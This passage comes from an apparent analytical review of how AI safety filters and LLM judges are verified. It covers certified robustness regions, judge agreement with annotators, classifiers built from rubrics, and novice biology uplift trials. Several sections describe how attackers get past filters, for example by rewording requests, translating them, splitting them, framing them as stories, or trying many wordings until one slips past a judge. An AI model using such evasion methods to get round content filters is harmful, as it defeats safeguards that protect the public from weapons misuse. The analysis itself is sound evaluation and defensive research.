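Better verifiers and training also raise the verification rate. The researchers trained networks on the hardest points they could find inside the fitted boxes and used Marabou, a more precise verifier. The rate for the boxes in the table rose to 45.12% on the robot task and 82.24% on the medical task. For the larger cubes, networks trained on those cubes reached 18.46% and 62.57%.

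The coverage figures in the table include regions where the proof failed. For their best later network, Casadio and colleagues also report that verified regions contained 21.65% of the altered robot questions and 70.6% of the altered medical ones. More than three-quarters of the altered robot questions therefore had no guarantee, although the classifier may still have labelled most of them correctly.

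Even these figures probably overstate how much of M(x) the regions contain. The test sentences came from the same kinds of programs as the sentences used to draw the regions, and many contained only typos or small changes of wording. A stricter test would be to hold back some of the human-written questions, draw regions around the rest, and count how many of the held-back questions fall inside.

### Sentences in the wrong region

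A verified region can also contain sentences of the wrong class. Vicuna reworded a user's question about whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask for disclosure. If both sentences lie in one verified region, the classifier gives them the same label and is wrong about the second.

Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error as the percentage of regions that contain at least one sentence from the other class. They altered sentences from the negative class, those that did not call for disclosure or were not medical, and checked whether any landed in a region meant for the positive class. The error was above zero in five of twelve experiments, all five on the robot task, and never exceeded 0.09%. There was one region for each of 3,400 questions, so 0.09% is about three regions. One of the misplaced sentences was "You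 a chump", an altered form of "Are you a chump?"

The low embedding error is encouraging, but annotators still found that 12% to 15% of alterations changed the label. The embedding error counts only sentences that began in the other class, so a robot question altered so much that it stopped being one still helped to define the region without counting as an error. A box drawn around 16 alterations, each with an independent 12% chance of changing the label, would contain at least one sentence whose label had changed 87% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in certain sentences, so the true figure may be lower, but the embedding error doesn't measure how much lower.

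Some of the labels are also doubtful. The collection lists "are robot you you a" as a question that doesn't require disclosure, because it is ungrammatical. But a program that shuffles the words of a genuine robot question could produce a very similar string, which the researchers would count as requiring disclosure.

### Attackers who do not start from a given input

All these measurements start from a known sentence and cover only what lies near it. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether real attackers work that way and found little reason to think that they must keep their changes too small to notice. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down, and a spammer has to get a message across but can word it however they like.

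A person seeking help with a weapon is in a similar position to the spammer. They need an answer to a certain question but have no reason to stay within two synonym substitutions of a prompt in the developer's test set. They can ask in another language, invent a story around the request or split it into parts. For this attacker, the inputs that a certified set omits matter more than the few it wrongly includes. Even a certificate covering every rewording of every known dangerous prompt would leave out questions that nobody had thought to include.

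This criticism is weaker when users are not trying to evade anything. Most people who ask a chatbot whether it is human just want to know, and their typos and small variations are much closer to what the regions contain.

### What a certificate over an imperfect set still excludes

Defenders of certification can reply that a proof over an imperfect set still rules out a known class of failures. Testing often cannot do this. In the experiments by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, an attack program made a classifier look almost three times as robust to typos as it was. A certificate for typos would have revealed the difference, even though it would not cover paraphrases.

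When B(x) contains sentences outside M(x), the harm depends on which label the proof guarantees. Casadio and colleagues propose filtering a chatbot's inputs with a small verified classifier, with proofs only for the class it must catch. A harmless sentence inside one of these verified regions causes a false alarm, which annoys a user but lets nothing dangerous through. If a developer instead verified regions of supposedly safe prompts, the filter would be guaranteed to pass any dangerous prompt inside them.

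The reply is strongest for sets that people can describe, such as all single typos in a given list of prompts, and weaker for regions of embedding space. Once a prompt arrives, a developer can get its label by running the classifier, so a proof adds knowledge only about prompts that have not arrived yet. The embedding gap makes it hard to say which prompts those are. A developer can truthfully report that no sentence in a region will escape the filter without being able to tell a regulator which sentences the region contains.

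The figures therefore support a limited case for enlarging certified sets. Regions fitted to language cover many more altered sentences than tiny cubes do, and training makes proofs for those regions much more likely to succeed. But the evidence comes from small classifiers and mostly from mild alterations, so it doesn't show that enlarging the regions further would bring them close to covering every sentence with the same meaning.

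Critics are right that these sets do not define meaning. Some certified balls contain other digits, and annotators disagree about which rewordings keep a label. That disagreement is a problem for any method of drawing B(x), because a more precise shape cannot settle where M(x) ends if people disagree about it. Proofs about such sets can still be useful. For example, a filter that provably catches 70.6% of altered medical questions helps someone who knows that the other 29.4% have no guarantee.

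## Whether judges and rubrics measure the harm they stand for

A bound such as BEAVER's on how often a trained judge rejects a model's answers is useful only if the judge's verdicts match the harm people want to prevent. For weapons advice, a company describes the danger in ordinary prose, someone writes a more detailed rubric, and a trained model applies the rubric to text. Each step can lose part of the meaning, and researchers have measured some of the losses.

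### How developers word the thresholds

Companies that build large models publish dangerous-capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

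OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. The baseline for that assistance is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to make a regulated or new threat from start to finish without human help. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this wording may change.

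These sentences supply part of the definition of uplift attempted earlier, namely the population H, people with a basic technical background, and the list of tasks T. OpenAI also fixes the baseline, so its threshold doesn't rise as AI tools spread. A new model can count as meaningful help even if a rival's free model already gives the same advice. But the thresholds use the words "significantly" and "meaningful" instead of a number for τ, and neither company gives a rule for computing p, the reader's chance of success. Anthropic writes of CB-1 that "it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold", but it gives Opus 5, and more recently Claude Sonnet 5.5, the protections meant for CB-1 models anyway.

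### From a rubric to a filter

Anthropic's main filter for such content starts from a written rubric. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rubric is a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and related kinds to allow. A language model writes many example prompts and answers for each item on the list, then rewords and translates them for variety. Developers then train classifiers on the examples. The 2025 system had one for prompts and another for answers.

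Each example takes its label from the rubric item that the language model was illustrating, so the classifiers learn that model's interpretation of the rubric. If the rubric omits a danger, or the model's examples misrepresent an item, the filter will probably have the same gap. But when developers learn of a new threat, they can add an item and generate new examples, which partly addresses the problem of open texture.

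On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Most of the extra refusals were probably false alarms, since few ordinary users ask about weapons. The refusal rate doesn't measure how much dangerous content gets through, because a filter that blocked nothing would add no refusals.

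*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares that design with three newer ones. In the newer designs, an "exchange classifier" reads the prompt and the answer together, so it can catch an answer that looks harmless without its question. The version built for everyday use begins with a linear probe, which needs little computation because it takes a weighted sum of numbers that the language model has already produced internally. A second stage combines a probe with a separate exchange classifier. Of the four systems, the everyday version withstood human attackers best and needed the least computation, and its developers considered its refusal rate acceptable in the first week of use.

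A filter also protects only the conversations it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not check contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

### How well judges agree with people

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its labels with people's. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of model safety in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and GPT-4o labelled the same answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

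κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If labels agreed 40% of the time by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that they matched on about 78% of answers. When the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", kappa rose only to 0.67.

Other results range from very good to very poor. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two recent language models and three people rated the severity of harm from 1 to 5. The models gave exactly the same rating as a person 84.7% of the time for written-out reasoning and 86.7% for final answers. They agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another, but the sample had only 80 examples. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) asked judges which of two answers was safer, and their choices matched people's 62% to 71% of the time. On self-harm, every judge matched people's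 choices less than 60% of the time.

Judges can also disagree with each other. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three open models, with 4, 8 and 27 billion parameters, to label about 280,000 answers from fifteen benchmarks. All three gave the same label on about 22% of the answers. If there were only two possible labels, this would be no better than chance, since three judges choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time. Some of the rubrics may offer more labels, which would lower the rate expected by chance, and two of the judges were small. The paper still uses the judges' majority vote for all its main results.

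These figures can't be combined into a general accuracy for judges because the models, rubrics and topics all differ. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognize explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Almost anyone can tell that a passage is violent, but judging financial advice requires knowing what will happen to someone who follows it. Laboratory advice related to weapons is more like the financial case. A judge that agreed perfectly with ordinary annotators about a protocol could still be wrong if none of them knew whether the protocol works.

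### The same answer in another style

A judge of harm should give an answer and its rewording the same label if both enable the same things. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested this by having a language model rewrite answers as stories, news items or bullet points. A human annotator gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the original labels.

The judges were less consistent. When the answers were rewritten as stories, the share of harmful answers labelled safe rose by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench judge, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. For Llama Guard, the share of safe answers labelled harmful rose instead, by 6 points. Putting the answers in bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. *Safer or Luckier?* likewise concludes that irrelevant features can sway judges. One of its tests pads an answer with words that add no information.

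Nobody designed the stories to deceive a judge, so a determined attacker could probably achieve much larger increases than these. The increases show that the judge itself lacks local robustness, for a perturbation set that matches sameness of meaning better than synonym swaps do. None of the certificates described earlier covers the change from a protocol to a story.

### A laboratory trial with novices

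A randomized trial can establish whether a text helps a particular group of readers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest such trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). From June to August 2025, the participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

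The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting a novice's chance of completing the sequence to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

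The attempted definition of uplift used a difference instead of a ratio. In this trial, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, and the usual approximation, which is rough for such small counts, gives an interval from about −9 to +6. If a regulator had set τ at 5 points, the trial could not have shown whether the models' uplift was above or below the limit.

Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. The observed rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with language models as without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Other results suggest a modest benefit. With language models, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared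 with 55.3% without, and a larger share reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

The trial cannot show what newer models would do, or what skilled users could get from the same models. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate.

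### The same generation of models on paper

On written tests, models of the same generation looked far more helpful. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who used language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all also available in the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues add that the leading model of 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems.

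A trial with people can also depend on a rubric. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calls those protections a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

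The written results and the laboratory result measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A plan can score well even if its author could not carry it out, and the laboratory trial did not cover planning or acquisition. But anyone who took the fourfold gain on paper as a measure of laboratory uplift would have badly overestimated the uplift for these novices, since Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate makes an effect above 2.6 unlikely.

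Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognize wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions, and that some skills are easier to learn from a demonstration. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, even an excellent judge cannot predict success well from text alone.

A later study of the participants' transcripts, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to mistakes in the text. It examined the DNA assembly task, where the trial's records had counted 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the correct materials, though only 12 of them produced the right DNA. Many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of them correct, and later used the wrong ones, so a lack of manual skill explains less of the gap than it first appeared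 to. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The coding rule "requested the correct materials" was plausible, but it did not measure what readers took it to mean.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial might find more uplift. Scores on written tests have risen. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 scored 0.59, while experts averaged 0.221. On the text-only questions, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 52% for another recent model and 21.1% for experts.

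Two models with similar test scores can still differ in practice. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, yet Anthropic judged it the weaker model for CB-2. Part of the evidence was a 24-hour exercise in which each model had to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 designs in one attempt after it gave up on avoiding the near-identical target, and none in the other. Three runs are little evidence, but the difference is large and did not show up in the shorter tests. Anthropic ran no trials with people for Opus 5. For the later Mythos 5.1 it did use tests run by people, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, and concluded that the model stayed below CB-2.

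### What it would take to validate a judge

The agreement studies compare a judge with people's opinions of a text. To validate a judge of uplift, researchers would have to compare its scores with what readers achieve. They could choose a harmless task that needs skills similar to those the harmful task needs, collect answers with a range of judge scores, and assign them to novices at random. They could then check whether novices given higher-scored answers succeed more often.

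Such a study would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 5% from one of 10%. Researchers could start at lower cost with Hong and colleagues' chat logs, using a judge to score each participant's conversations and testing whether the scores predict who completed which step. Simple measures would not be enough, since neither how much people used the models nor how many images they uploaded predicted success in the cell-growing task.

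Passing this test would validate a judge for ordinary use by readers like the participants, on answers like those in the study. A judge can have high average agreement and still fail on every rare case. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the correct labels 99.99% of the time and misses every harmful answer. Researchers can correct for this by testing the judge on a sample with many harmful answers, as *Chain of Risk* did with a balanced sample, but the resulting miss rate is still an average over the answers they collected.

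An attacker doesn't draw answers from that sample. Suppose a judge misses one in 1,000 harmful answers, and an attacker can obtain 5,000 wordings of the same advice. If the misses were independent, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one wording got past the judge. Real misses cluster, as they did when answers were turned into stories, so an attacker who had found a style the judge often misses would need only a few attempts, and some others would need far more.

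Tests with human attackers come closer to measuring this. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, testers tried to defeat the filters, and the researchers recorded how many serious vulnerabilities they found per thousand queries and how many hours they took to find the first. These figures estimate how much work those testers needed to find a vulnerability, and a more skilled attacker or an automated search might find one sooner.
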